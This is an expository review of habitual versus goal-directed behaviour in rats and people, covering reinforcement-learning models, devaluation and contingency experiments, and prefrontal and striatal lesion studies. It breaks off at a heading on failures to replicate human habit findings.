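# Habitual and goal-directed control in the brain, and how the brain chooses between them

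## Two ways to choose an action

Animals and people can act through habitual or goal-directed control. A habit is an action that a situation triggers, regardless of the present value of the action's outcome. A goal-directed action is one that the animal chooses because it expects the action to bring an outcome it wants now. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, by Drummond and Niv, gives the example of someone who has moved house. They can plan a new route home from work, but may turn towards their old address out of habit while talking to a friend. Psychologists drew the distinction from experiments on animal learning. Neuroscientists now often express it in terms of reinforcement learning, the theory of how an animal or a machine can learn from reward which actions to take.

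Many of the experiments start with a hungry rat in a chamber that contains a lever and a food magazine, a small recess behind a flap. Pressing the lever drops a pellet into the magazine, and the rat must push the flap to reach it. After some training the rat does both promptly, but an observer cannot tell from this alone why it presses the lever. It may press because it is hungry and expects a pellet, or the sight of the lever may trigger the movement because pressing has produced food there before.

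### Thorndike and Tolman

In *Animal Intelligence* (1911), the American psychologist Edward Thorndike explained learned behaviour by connections between situations and responses, and set out two laws for how these connections change. Under the law of effect, a connection strengthens when satisfaction closely follows the response, so the animal is more likely to repeat the response when the situation returns. Discomfort weakens the connection. Thorndike defined satisfaction by behaviour, as a state of affairs that the animal does nothing to avoid and often works to attain or keep. Under the law of exercise, a connection also strengthens with the number of times the animal has made the response in that situation.

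On this account, the pellet strengthens a link between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing, but the link includes nothing about the pellet. The rat could therefore keep pressing with no idea of what pressing brings. Thorndike thought that his two laws explained all learning, and he argued against the view that the idea of an act's result can by itself produce the act.

Edward Tolman held that animals do learn what their actions lead to. He thought that rats in a maze form a "cognitive map" of it and use the map to find their way. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) reviews the evidence. Rats that have explored a maze with no reward in it later learn the way to a reward there faster than rats new to the maze. Psychologists call this latent learning. It is hard to explain by the law of effect, because no turn was rewarded during the exploration.

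Rats that press levers also learn about the outcome itself. In one experiment, thirsty rats learned to press for either water or a salt solution. When experimenters later deprived them of salt and gave them nothing for pressing, the rats that had earned the salt solution pressed more than the others. They had learned something about the taste of their reward when salt was of no use to them.

Historians disagree about how sharp the break between the two men was. Many philosophers and psychologists think Tolman abandoned behaviourism, the school that built psychology on observable behaviour, with his 1948 article "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men". Delmore (2025) disputes this in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* and treats the article as part of an older quarrel among behaviourists.

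Maze experiments were also hard to interpret because, as Dolan and Dayan point out, an experimenter has little control over which stimuli a rat responds to in a maze. Navigation may rely on specialized spatial abilities, or the rat may merely approach cues that it associates with food. Researchers therefore turned to levers, which required a definition of goal-directed action that did not mention space.

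### Two criteria for a goal-directed action

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues defined an action as goal-directed if it depends on both knowledge of the relation between the action and its outcome and a desire for that outcome at the moment of choice. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, describe this as an interaction between a belief about what the action causes and a desire for that outcome.

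Each criterion implies a test. If the rat presses because it wants the pellet, it should press less once it no longer wants pellets. If it presses because it believes that pressing produces pellets, it should press less once pellets arrive just as often without a press. Habitual pressing does not drop in either case. Speed and smoothness are not part of the definition, so a rat that presses fluently may still be pressing to get the food.

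### States, actions and long-run value

Reinforcement learning puts these ideas in mathematical form. The theory divides a task into states, which are the situations an animal can be in, and the actions available in each state. An action takes the animal to a new state, which sometimes depends partly on chance. It may also bring a reward, which is a number for how good the immediate result is. For the rat, "lever present, magazine empty" is one state and "pellet in the magazine" is another. Pressing the lever takes the rat from the first state to the second but brings no reward. The reward comes when the rat pushes the flap and eats. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

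Pressing is worth something only because of what follows, so the animal has to compare actions by their long-run value. This value is usually written Q(s,a), the total reward the animal can expect if it takes action a in state s and carries on from there.

Delay makes this value hard to learn. Thorndike imagined four boxes whose doors open 1, 5, 50 and 500 seconds after a cat turns a button. He expected the cat to learn fastest in the 1-second box and almost certainly never to learn in the 500-second box. Reinforcement learning has two general ways to deal with this problem.

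### Model-free learning

Model-free learning estimates how good an action is from past rewards, without representing what the action leads to. The animal keeps a cached value for each action in each state. This is a stored number for the action's expected long-run reward, and it carries no information about what the reward is. After every action the animal corrects the number:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

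The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old stored value. Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the animal has now reached, and a′ is the action it takes there. The learning rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the stored value. The discount factor γ (gamma), also between 0 and 1, sets how much later reward counts relative to immediate reward.

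The expression in square brackets is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward the animal had predicted. The error is positive when the outcome is better than predicted, which raises the value, and negative when it is worse, which lowers it. The term γQ(s′,a′) accounts for delayed reward. The animal uses its current estimate for the next step in place of all the reward still to come, so it can update the value without waiting for the final outcome.

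*Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman) describes this strategy as roughly a form of Thorndike's law of effect, since actions that led to reward become more likely. The formula also limits this learning, because a reward that the animal fully predicts produces no prediction error and so strengthens nothing further. The formula cannot explain latent learning. In a maze without reward, an animal whose values all start at zero never has a prediction error, so its values stay at zero however long it explores.

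### Model-based planning

Model-based planning computes how good an action is from a learned model of its consequences. In *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) divide this model into transitions (which states an action leads to, and with what probability), outcomes (what the animal finds there) and utilities (how much the animal wants each outcome in its present condition). Reinforcement-learning theory usually merges outcomes and utilities into a single reward number. Daw and colleagues separate them because a full stomach changes how much a rat values a food pellet without changing what is in the food magazine.

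With such a model the animal can work out a value when it needs one:

Q(s,a) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [R(s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)]

The sign Σ means a sum over every state s′ that might come next. P(s′|s,a) is the learned probability that action a in state s leads to s′, and R(s′) is the present worth of any outcome in s′. The last term, maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′), is the value of the best action available in s′, and γ is the discount factor as before. The animal finds that best value by applying the same formula at the next step, and so on until the sequence ends. The possibilities branch at each step, so the method is also called tree search. If a lever delivered a pellet worth 1 on four presses out of five, the sum for pressing would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.8 with no discounting.

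### The lever and the magazine, worked through

Suppose that every press delivers a pellet, that a pellet is worth 1 to the hungry rat, that γ is 1 and α is 0.5, and that all cached values start at 0. On the first trial, the press brings no reward and leads to a state in which every action still has a value of 0, so the cached value of pressing stays at 0. Pushing the flap then brings a reward of 1 against a prediction of 0, and the cached value of pushing rises by half of that error, to 0.5. The value of pressing starts to rise one trial later, when the press leads to a state where pushing is worth 0.5. It reaches 0.25 on that second trial and about 0.99 after ten trials.

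With tree search, a rat can work out the value of pressing sooner. If it has seen the sequence once and takes it to be reliable, it can already compute that pressing leads to a pellet in the magazine, that pushing the flap then yields the pellet, and that the pellet is worth 1.

Suppose the rat then stops wanting pellets, either because it has eaten its fill or because an experimenter has paired pellets with illness somewhere away from the lever. The utility of a pellet drops from 1 to 0. The next time the rat sees the lever, tree search runs through the same steps, reaches a worthless pellet, and returns 0 for pressing. The cached value is still 0.99, because only a prediction error would change it and nothing has happened at the lever to cause one.

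| Point in the example | Cached value of pressing | Cached value of pushing the flap | Tree search, value of pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| After trial 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| After trial 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| After trial 3 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1 |
| After trial 10 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Pellet loses its value, no new trial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0 |
| After trial 11, rat eats a worthless pellet | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0 |
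| After trial 12 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| After trial 13 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0 |

The last rows show what happens if training resumes and the rat eats the pellets anyway. The first worthless pellet lowers the value of pushing the flap but not the value of pressing the lever, because pushing the flap still had a high value when the rat pressed. The value of pressing starts to fall only on the following trial. Outcome devaluation uses this difference between the two methods. Researchers make a reward unwanted after training and see whether the action that earned it becomes less frequent.

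### What each method costs

Choosing by cached values takes little computation, because the animal only looks up one number for each available action and picks the action with the highest. The values also take little storage. A world of 100 states with four actions in each needs 400 numbers. But learning accurate values takes many trials, because the method trains each estimate on other estimates, which are themselves wrong early in training. The animal also can't correct a value by reasoning. Drummond and Niv point out that a cached value is a sum whose parts the animal never stored, so someone who hears that a road is closed cannot subtract that road's contribution. The value falls only after the person has driven to the closure, perhaps several times.

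Tree search uses experience far better. One report of the closed road changes one entry in the model, and every route the person computes afterwards reflects the closure. But the model takes more memory. For the same 100 states, a complete table of transitions has 40,000 entries (100 × 4 × 100), though most are zero if each action leads to only a few states. The search must also hold its intermediate results in working memory.

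The biggest drawback of tree search is the time it takes. With two actions at every step, a full search compares four sequences at a depth of two, 1,024 at a depth of ten and about a million at a depth of twenty, and chance adds more branches. An animal can search faster by pruning, which means exploring only some of the branches, but it may then miss a reward or a danger on a branch it skipped. An unlimited tree search would make the best use of everything the animal has learned, but the search a real brain can carry out is slower than a look-up and sometimes less accurate.

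### The step from behaviour to algorithm

Daw and colleagues proposed that habits come from model-free learning and goal-directed actions from model-based planning. Kool and colleagues call this pairing a "central tenet" of modern reinforcement-learning theory, but it is still a hypothesis. Researchers define habits and goal-directed actions by how behaviour responds to change, whereas "model-free" and "model-based" describe ways of computing a value, and different computations can produce the same behaviour.

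The hypothesis had good grounds. Like habits, cached values do not adjust when an outcome is devalued, and brief bursts of firing in the brain's dopamine neurons closely resemble the reward prediction error. However, *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* raises the objection that model-free learning depends entirely on the reward value of outcomes, while a habit is supposed to be independent of outcomes. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* therefore returns to Thorndike's law of exercise and models habit as the repetition of past actions, without using values.

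The link between goal-directed action and tree search is no more secure. Daw and colleagues conceded that the animal tasks were much too simple to show whether rats carry out a full search. A rat would also stop pressing for a devalued pellet if it had only stored which food each action leads to and checked how much it wanted that food now.

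## Devaluation experiments in animals and the brain regions they identified

A devaluation experiment can show whether a rat's present desire for a food affects how much it presses a lever for that food, but not how the rat works out what a press is worth. Perez and Dickinson illustrate the method with an experiment that Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of pellet, sugar or grain, and received the other kind whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then took the lever away and made the rats ill after they ate one of the two kinds, until they refused to eat it. For some rats this was the pellet they had earned, and for others it was the free one. When the experimenters returned the lever, pressing it no longer produced anything, and the rats that had rejected the earned pellet pressed less than those that had rejected the free one.

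### Why the experiment has these steps

The free pellets were a control. Every rat had eaten both foods in the chamber and had become ill after one of them, so any general effect of illness, such as weakness or a dislike of the chamber, should have slowed all the rats equally. The groups differed only in whether they became ill after the food they had pressed for or after the free food. Any difference in pressing between the groups must therefore come from something the rats knew about the link between lever and pellet.

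Experimenters remove the lever during the illness treatment so that the rats learn nothing new about pressing it. If the rats could press and then eat a nauseating pellet, even a purely habitual response would weaken. Experimenters also withhold pellets during the final extinction test, so the rats cannot learn at the lever that the pellets are now unpleasant. Unrewarded pressing declines even if the pellets have not been devalued, so the test has to be short. For the same reason, the rats should be compared with control animals in the same test, not with their own pressing during training.

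Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, used a fuller version of the illness treatment. Their rats earned pellets on one lever and a vanilla-flavoured sugar solution on another. On one day of each two-day cycle, a rat consumed one food and then received an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. On the other day, it consumed the other food and received a harmless saline injection. After five cycles, each rat had an aversion to one food, had consumed the other safely, and had received the same number of injections after each.

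The first cycle took place in a separate feeding room and the other four in the lever chambers, with the levers withdrawn. The location may matter a good deal, because in experiments for a Bordeaux thesis, *Coordination des actions et des habitudes*, devaluation outside the training context had no effect on rats' pressing. A rat can therefore look habitual in the test because its aversion does not carry over between rooms.

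Hu and colleagues also made the levers deliver food again after the extinction test. Such a reacquisition test can show whether the aversion has worn off, because a pellet the rat finds disgusting should not sustain either habitual or goal-directed pressing. If the rat presses eagerly for the pellet, the devaluation has failed, and the rat's earlier persistence in the extinction test is not evidence of habit.

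Researchers can also devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice drank one of two flavours of a liquid food for 45 minutes before a test without rewards. On one day they drank the flavour they had earned by pressing, and on another day they drank the alternative flavour. Each mouse could serve as its own control because fullness, unlike a learned aversion, wears off. The day with the alternative flavour controlled for the possibility that a full animal may press less for any food. The experimenters varied the order of the two days across mice and checked that the mice had drunk similar amounts on both. After limited training, the mice pressed less when they were full of the flavour they had earned than when they were full of the alternative.

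### What pushes an action towards habit

Practice is the best-known factor in whether devaluation changes behavior. In the early experiments, moderately trained rats pressed much less after devaluation, while extensively trained rats kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. Drummond and Niv give four and fifteen daily sessions as examples of short and extensive training. Adams was the first to report this effect of training, in 1982, in rats on several ratio schedules, which base reward on the number of presses. According to Perez and Dickinson, other researchers have replicated the effect many times.

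Insensitivity to devaluation is only the absence of an effect, so independent evidence of habit is valuable. In 2015, Thrailkill and Bouton found such evidence by testing some rats in a different chamber from the one where they had learned to press. After limited training, changing chambers did not alter the devaluation effect. After longer training, when devaluation no longer affected pressing, changing chambers reduced pressing overall. This is what we would expect if the sights and smells of the training chamber trigger the habit.

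The rule that links presses to food also affects whether devaluation reduces pressing. On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance of producing food, say one in twenty. On an interval schedule, food becomes available only after some time has passed, and the next press collects it. Nectar in a flower is a natural example, since a bee that has emptied the flower gains nothing by returning at once. Perez and Dickinson report that the first attempts to show a devaluation effect in rats, from 1974 to 1980, all used interval schedules and failed. Adams and Dickinson, who did find the effect, used a ratio schedule.

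Dickinson and colleagues compared ratio and interval schedules directly in 1983. Ratio schedules usually produce faster pressing, and so different amounts of food, which would have confounded the comparison. They controlled for this by yoking, which means matching one animal's rewards to another's. One group of ratio-trained rats had the same chance of food per press as interval-trained rats. In a second comparison, a group on an interval schedule received the same number of pellets per minute as ratio-trained rats. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the ratio-trained rats in both comparisons, so neither the chance of reward per press nor the rate of reward could explain the difference.

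Training with a choice of actions keeps behavior goal-directed even on interval schedules. In 2010, Kosaki and Dickinson trained one group of rats with two levers, one for grain pellets and the other for a sugar solution. A second group had a single lever that produced one of these foods, and received the other free at the same rate. After 20 sessions, the experimenters devalued one food. The two-lever rats then pressed the lever for that food less, but the one-lever rats pressed just as much whichever food was devalued. The two-lever rats still showed the effect when only one lever was present in the test, so it came from their training rather than from having a choice during the test.

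The two levers must also produce different foods. Holland showed this in 2004 with two groups of rats that could each make two responses on interval schedules. After extended training, devaluation affected the rats that earned a different food with each response, but not those that earned the same food with both.

Hu and colleagues tested whether rats must be free to choose between two levers to keep goal-directed control. They presented the levers one at a time over 15 sessions. In their first experiment, food became available every 15 seconds on average for one group and every 90 seconds for the other. The group with frequent rewards earned about 1,400 and became insensitive to devaluation, while the other group earned about 470 and remained sensitive. Alternating between two levers can therefore preserve goal-directed control without free choice, but it may fail to do so when rewards are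 frequent.

The difference might have come from the total number of rewards rather than their rate, so a second experiment swapped the totals. Both groups were then sensitive to devaluation. The 15-second schedule had produced a habit with 1,400 rewards in the first experiment, but it did not with 470 in the second. The 90-second schedule did not produce a habit even with 1,400 rewards. Habit in this setting seems to need rewards that are both frequent and numerous. However, the swap also changed how long each lever stayed available, from five minutes in both groups to about one minute in one group and 24 in the other, and this may have contributed to the result.

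An action's distance from its reward also affects its sensitivity to devaluation. Drummond and Niv describe a 2005 experiment in which Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food. When the rats were full and no food followed, they still pressed the lever but pulled the chain much less, so the first step looked habitual and the last looked goal-directed. Delay can have a similar effect on a single action. Urcelay and Jonkman found in 2019 that a 20-second wait between a lever press and the food abolished sensitivity to devaluation. In 2005 Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the uncertainty in each controller's estimates explains the effects of practice and of distance from reward.

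### Contingency degradation

Researchers use contingency degradation to test the second criterion for goal-directed action, a belief about what the action causes. They keep the food as attractive as before but also deliver it when the animal does not press.

Hammond introduced the procedure for rats that could press a lever freely in 1980. He fixed the chance that the first press in any second would bring a reward, and varied the chance of a free reward at the end of a second without a press. When the two chances were equal, the rats did not keep up the pressing they had learned earlier. This suggested that they were sensitive to whether pressing made a reward more likely, but they may have pressed less because they were busy collecting and eating the free food.

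Balleine and Dickinson used a better control in 1998. They trained rats to press for one food, with a 5% chance of food per press, then added a 5% chance of free food in every second without a press. For some rats the free food was the same as the earned food, so a rat would have received about three portions a minute whether it pressed once a second or never. Other rats received a different food free. They spent as much time collecting and eating, but pressing still controlled which food they got. These rats pressed more than the rats for which the two foods were the same, so the interruption from eating cannot be the whole explanation.

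### A theory based on correlated rates

The yoked rats of 1983 had the same chance of reward after each response, but they differed in how devaluation affected their responding. This is a problem for most theories of learning, in which the chance of reward after an action determines how strongly an animal comes to expect that reward. Dickinson proposed in 1985 that animals learn about the consequences of an action from the correlation between how fast they respond and how fast rewards arrive. Perez and Dickinson turned this proposal into a mathematical model.

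Suppose an animal presses B times a minute. On a ratio schedule, the reward rate is Y = nB, where n is the chance of reward per press. If n is 1/20, 10 presses a minute earn 0.5 rewards and 20 presses earn 1. On an interval schedule, a common approximation is Y = B/(tB + a), where t is the average interval and a is a constant that depends on the animal's pattern of pressing. If t is one minute and a is 1, doubling the presses from 10 to 20 a minute raises the reward rate only from 0.91 to 0.95. An animal on an interval schedule therefore sees almost no benefit from extra effort, unlike one on a ratio schedule.

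The model divides recent experience into samples of 20 seconds and keeps the last 20 of them in memory, a little under seven minutes. For each sample it holds the number of responses, b, and the number of rewards, r. It then calculates the ordinary correlation coefficient:

correlation = cov(b, r) / (s_b × s_r)

Here cov(b, r) is the covariance, a measure of how much the two counts rise and fall together, and s_b and s_r are their standard deviations. With a memory of only four samples, if the rat presses 4, 8, 12 and 16 times and receives 0, 1, 1 and 2 pellets, the correlation is about 0.95. If it presses steadily, 10, 10, 11 and 9 times, and receives 1, 0, 1 and 1 pellets, the correlation is 0. The steady rat earns three pellets instead of four, but its recent experience does not link more pressing to more food.

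This correlation sets the strength of goal-directed control, g. A separate habit strength, h, grows from rewarded repetition. A rewarded response raises h in proportion to 1 − (h + g), and an unrewarded response lowers it in proportion to h + g. The two strengths add up to determine the probability of a response:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ(I·g + h − C)))

The term I is 1 while the animal wants the reward and 0 after complete devaluation, so devaluation removes g but leaves h unchanged. The constant C sets the total strength at which a response has a 50% probability, and τ (tau) sets how sharply the probability changes around that point. Perez and Dickinson chose to add g and h because, in the 1983 results, the ratio-trained rats pressed at about the same rate after devaluation as the interval-trained rats, as if both groups had the same amount of habit and only the ratio group also had goal-directed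 strength.

In this model, overtraining produces habits because practice makes pressing regular. When the number of presses hardly varies from one sample to the next, it cannot correlate strongly with the number of rewards, so g falls and h rises. Training with two levers prevents this. Kosaki and Dickinson's rats switched levers about every 10 seconds, so each lever had periods with presses and rewards and periods with neither, which keeps the correlation high. If both levers produce the same food, the food keeps arriving while the rat presses the other lever, and the correlation disappears, which is consistent with Holland's result.

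The model can also explain why, as DeRusso and colleagues reported in 2010, extended training produced habits on random-interval schedules but not on fixed-interval ones. When the interval is fixed, rats slow down after each reward and speed up as the next one approaches, so their pressing stays uneven and correlated with reward even after long practice. This result is among the better evidence for the theory, because pressing faster brings equally little overall benefit on both schedules, and only the pattern of pressing over short periods differs.

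The model also implies that withholding rewards should never weaken goal-directed knowledge. Without rewards in memory, the model cannot calculate a correlation, so g stays at its last value. Responses still fade when rewards are withheld because h becomes negative and cancels g. Rescorla had already found something similar in 1993. He trained rats on two responses with different rewards, withheld all reward for one response until it faded, and then restored it with a third reward. When he devalued one of the original rewards, the response that had earned it dropped just as much whether or not it had previously gone unrewarded.

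Other results do not fit the model. It predicts that ratio and interval schedules will produce equal rates of pressing once habits take over, but the difference persists in real animals. Perez and Dickinson explain that interval schedules reward pauses, since food is more likely to be waiting after a longer gap, and the model's habit system cannot learn about pauses. Experiments with an interval schedule that does not reward pauses have had mixed results. Two studies in rats found no lasting difference from ratio schedules, as the model predicts, while one in rats and one in humans did find a difference.

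Goal-directed control can depend on the situation. Colwill and Rescorla showed in 1991 that rats can learn that a response leads to one food during one signal and to a different food during another. After one food was devalued, the rats responded less during the signal in which the response had led to that food. The model also cannot represent this knowledge, because it uses a correlation calculated over all recent presses.

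### Two neighbouring areas of prefrontal cortex

Behavioural results alone do not show whether one system changes gradually with practice or two systems compete. To investigate this, Killcross and Coutureau (2003) studied the medial prefrontal cortex, a region near the midline at the front of the brain. In *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats*, they compared rats with lesions (deliberate damage) in either the prelimbic cortex or the neighbouring infralimbic cortex, which lies below it. They measured how sensitive each rat was to the value of its reward after limited and after extended training.

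| Rats | After limited training | After extended training |
|---|---|---|
| Without lesions | Sensitive to the reward's value | Insensitive |
| Prelimbic lesion | Insensitive | Insensitive |
| Infralimbic lesion | Sensitive | Sensitive |

Rats with prelimbic lesions responded habitually even early in training, while rats with infralimbic lesions remained goal-directed even after extensive training. Killcross and Coutureau concluded that the prelimbic region supports voluntary responding and that the infralimbic region allows extended training to override it.

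This pattern is a double dissociation, in which damage to each of two regions impairs a different function and spares the other. The prelimbic result alone would have been weak evidence, because the lesion might have made the rats worse at anything difficult, and adjusting to a new value may be harder than repeating a movement. But a general loss of ability cannot explain why overtrained rats with infralimbic damage adjusted better than healthy ones. The infralimbic lesion, in turn, might have slowed all learning and kept the rats at an early stage of practice, but a general slowing would not explain why prelimbic damage made rats insensitive to devaluation after only limited training. A single process that moves from flexible to rigid with experience would need a further assumption to explain both results, whereas two processes that depend on partly separate tissue would explain them directly.

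The infralimbic experiments also help show whether overtraining erases goal-directed knowledge or habits merely override it. The lesion result fits both possibilities, since the lesion could have prevented either one. Silencing the habit system late in training is a better test, because it should restore goal-directed control only if the knowledge has survived. Dolan and Dayan report that temporary inactivation of the infralimbic cortex interferes with the expression of habits, which favours an override. This finding fits poorly with Perez and Dickinson's model, in which the strength of goal-directed control itself declines during long training on one lever.

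The effect of a lesion depends on when it is made. Dolan and Dayan describe experiments in which prelimbic damage before training prevented goal-directed control, while the same damage after training left it intact. Temporary inactivation experiments in the Bordeaux thesis also suggested that the prelimbic cortex is crucial for a short time, while the animal learns what its action produces. Other regions must therefore retain or use this knowledge afterwards.

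### The striatum and its connections

One candidate is in the striatum, a large structure deep in the brain that receives signals from much of the cortex. Killcross and Coutureau note that the upper part of the prelimbic cortex projects to the dorsomedial striatum, the part of the upper striatum nearest the midline. The dorsolateral striatum lies further out.

Yin and colleagues studied the dorsolateral striatum in 2004, and Drummond and Niv describe the result. After extensive training and devaluation of the food, rats given sham surgery, which leaves the brain undamaged, kept pressing. Rats with lesions of the dorsolateral striatum pressed less, as if they had never formed the habit. Blocking dopamine transmission to this region during training had a similar effect.

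The companion experiments of 2005 on the dorsomedial striatum produced the opposite pattern. Dolan and Dayan report that rats with lesions there behave habitually early in training, when intact rats would still respond to the value of the food. The striatum thus shows the same double dissociation as the prefrontal cortex. The dorsomedial striatum and the prelimbic cortex support goal-directed action, and the dorsolateral striatum and the infralimbic cortex support habit.

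Goal-directed control involves more than these two regions. An animal must know which action produces a food and what that food is currently worth. Dolan and Dayan cite evidence from rodents, monkeys and people that the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobe, helps represent these values. They also list the basolateral amygdala as a possible contributor to choices that use a cognitive map.

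### What a lesion cannot show

A lesion can show that an animal needs a region for some behaviour, but not what the region computes. Rats without a working prelimbic cortex might fail to learn that pressing produces pellets, or they might learn this but fail to combine it with the pellets' new value. Either failure would leave them pressing after devaluation, just as a habit would. For the same reason, the lesion results support two separable processes but do not show that one is tree search and the other a store of cached values.

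Contingency tests might help distinguish these possibilities, but their results conflict. Dolan and Dayan report that prelimbic lesions abolish sensitivity to both contingency degradation and devaluation. Coutureau, Esclassan and colleagues (2012) made larger medial prefrontal lesions and concluded, in *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes*, that the region is not critical for adapting to a changed contingency. If that is right, rats can detect that an action no longer affects the outcome without this part of the brain, even though they seem to need it to learn which outcome the action produces.

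The anatomy also does not divide neatly into two parallel circuits. The prelimbic cortex connects to the dorsomedial striatum, as expected of two regions that serve the same kind of control. But Dolan and Dayan point out that no direct projection is known from the infralimbic cortex to the dorsolateral striatum. These two habit regions may interact through the amygdala or other structures, or may contribute to habits in different ways. Researchers also disagree about which part of the primate brain corresponds to the rat's infralimbic cortex, which makes it hard to apply the infralimbic findings to humans.

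### When overtraining fails to produce a habit

All these experiments assume that enough practice makes an ordinary rat's behavior habitual, but it often doesn't. Smeets, Minnaard and colleagues (2022) trained rats the longest, in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*. The rats pressed a lever for small amounts of alcohol on a random-ratio schedule that required three presses on average, in four half-hour sessions a week. The researchers tested them after 50 sessions and again after at least 100, which takes about 25 weeks at that pace.

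The rats could drink alcohol for 45 minutes before one ten-minute extinction test and a weak sugar solution for 45 minutes before the other. The 47 rats in the analysis pressed far less after alcohol than after sugar, and the effect was not reliably smaller after 100 sessions than after 50. The group as a whole did not form a habit, although some rats became less sensitive to devaluation with further training and others became more sensitive.

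Alcohol complicates the interpretation because a sedated rat would press less even if it were pressing out of habit, and would then look goal-directed. Smeets and colleagues found a similar effect when they repeated the test with alcohol at half the strength. They also replaced the sugar solution with water to make sure that sugar was not the cause. These controls make sedation an unlikely explanation, though the weaker drink was still alcohol and they used it only at the earlier stage of training. They acknowledge that other laboratories have found that animals seek alcohol, cocaine and nicotine out of habit after long training.

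Food rewards have produced the same result without the problem of sedation. In one experiment in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, ten rats had constant access to a lever and earned a sugar reward for every five presses. They responded to devaluation after 5, 22 and 43 sessions. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) found that goal-directed control even appeared to grow with practice, on both fixed and random ratios.

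These are all ratio schedules, which suggests that a clear link between effort and food protects goal-directed control. The table lists their results beside those from interval schedules.

| Experiment | Schedule | Training | Did devaluation reduce pressing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosaki and Dickinson, one lever | Interval | 20 sessions | No |
| Kosaki and Dickinson, two levers, two foods | Interval | 20 sessions | Yes |
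| Jonkman and colleagues (2010) | Interval | Up to 20 sessions | Yes |
| Hu and colleagues, frequent reward | Interval, 15 seconds | 15 sessions, 1,400 rewards | No |
| Hu and colleagues, infrequent reward | Interval, 90 seconds | 15 sessions, 470 rewards | Yes |
| *Lever Insertion*, lever always available | Ratio, five presses | 43 sessions | Yes |
| Smeets and colleagues | Ratio, three presses on average | At least 100 sessions | Yes |

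The schedule explains part of this pattern, but not why Jonkman's rats stayed sensitive to devaluation through 20 sessions on an interval schedule when Kosaki and Dickinson's rats with one lever did not. It also doesn't explain why the rats in Adams's 1982 study became habitual on ratio schedules. Hu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which rats on a 45-second interval schedule were insensitive to devaluation after moderate training and became sensitive with more, the reverse of the usual order. The proposed reason is that infrequent rewards slow learning about what an action produces, so a rat may fail the devaluation test because it has not yet learned the outcome, rather than because it has formed a habit.

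Perez and Dickinson argue that the result depends on whether the animal still experiences a correlation between pressing and reward over short periods, and not directly on the schedule or the amount of training. This could reconcile many of the conflicting findings, since pressing may become regular in one laboratory and stay uneven in another. But in their own simulations, goal-directed strength declines with practice on ratio schedules too, so their account does not easily explain the rats that stayed sensitive to devaluation for 100 sessions. Pauses to drink may have kept those rats' pressing uneven. To test the account, researchers would have to calculate the correlation from each animal's record of presses and rewards, and show that it predicts which animals become habitual.

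Differences in cues may also explain the conflicting results. In *Lever Insertion*, rats with constant access to the lever stayed goal-directed, but rats that worked for the same sugar solution in separate trials quickly became insensitive to devaluation. The sudden appearance of a lever may be a strong signal that triggers the response. Hu and colleagues cite other studies in which lights or tones that reliably predicted reward promoted insensitivity, and making those signals less reliable restored goal-directed control. Smeets and colleagues also suggest that the strength of cues may explain why results differ. But in their own experiment, they withdrew the levers after each reward and reinserted them for the next trial, and the rats did not become habitual.

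Part of the disagreement may come from counting only presses. Garr and Delamater, in *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity*, trained rats on a sequence of actions for 20 or 60 days and found both groups equally goal-directed on an overall measure of performance. But devaluation affected the time the rats took to start and to complete the sequence differently in the two groups. Practice had changed how the reward's value influenced the behaviour, which could not be seen from a count of completed sequences.

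Overtraining sometimes fails to produce habits, which also limits what lesion studies can establish. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum or the infralimbic cortex can restore sensitivity to devaluation only if healthy rats lose it under the same training. If healthy rats stay goal-directed, there is no habit for a lesion to remove, so a lesion that has no effect does not show whether the region supports habits.

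## Attempts to produce and measure habits in people

Practice does not always lead rats to form habits, and the effect has been even harder to produce in people. By 2018, only one published experiment (Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty, 2009) had shown that longer training makes people less sensitive to the value of an outcome. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues describe its method closely in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) because they tried to repeat it.

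The volunteers lay in a brain scanner and watched abstract images. One image meant that pressing one key could earn M&Ms, another meant that pressing a different key could earn corn chips, and a third meant a rest. They could press as often as they liked. Presses earned snacks on an interval schedule averaging ten seconds, the kind that favours habits in rats. Sixteen people trained for one day and 15 for three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant and returned to the keys for a short extinction test.

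The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, while the three-day group kept pressing for it. Activity in the posterior putamen, which corresponds roughly to the rat's dorsolateral striatum, also increased during training. The difference between the groups was large, with a standardized effect size of 0.78. De Wit and colleagues calculated that they would need only 16 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. But they planned for at least 24 people in each group because small experiments often overestimate effects.

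### Failures to repeat the result

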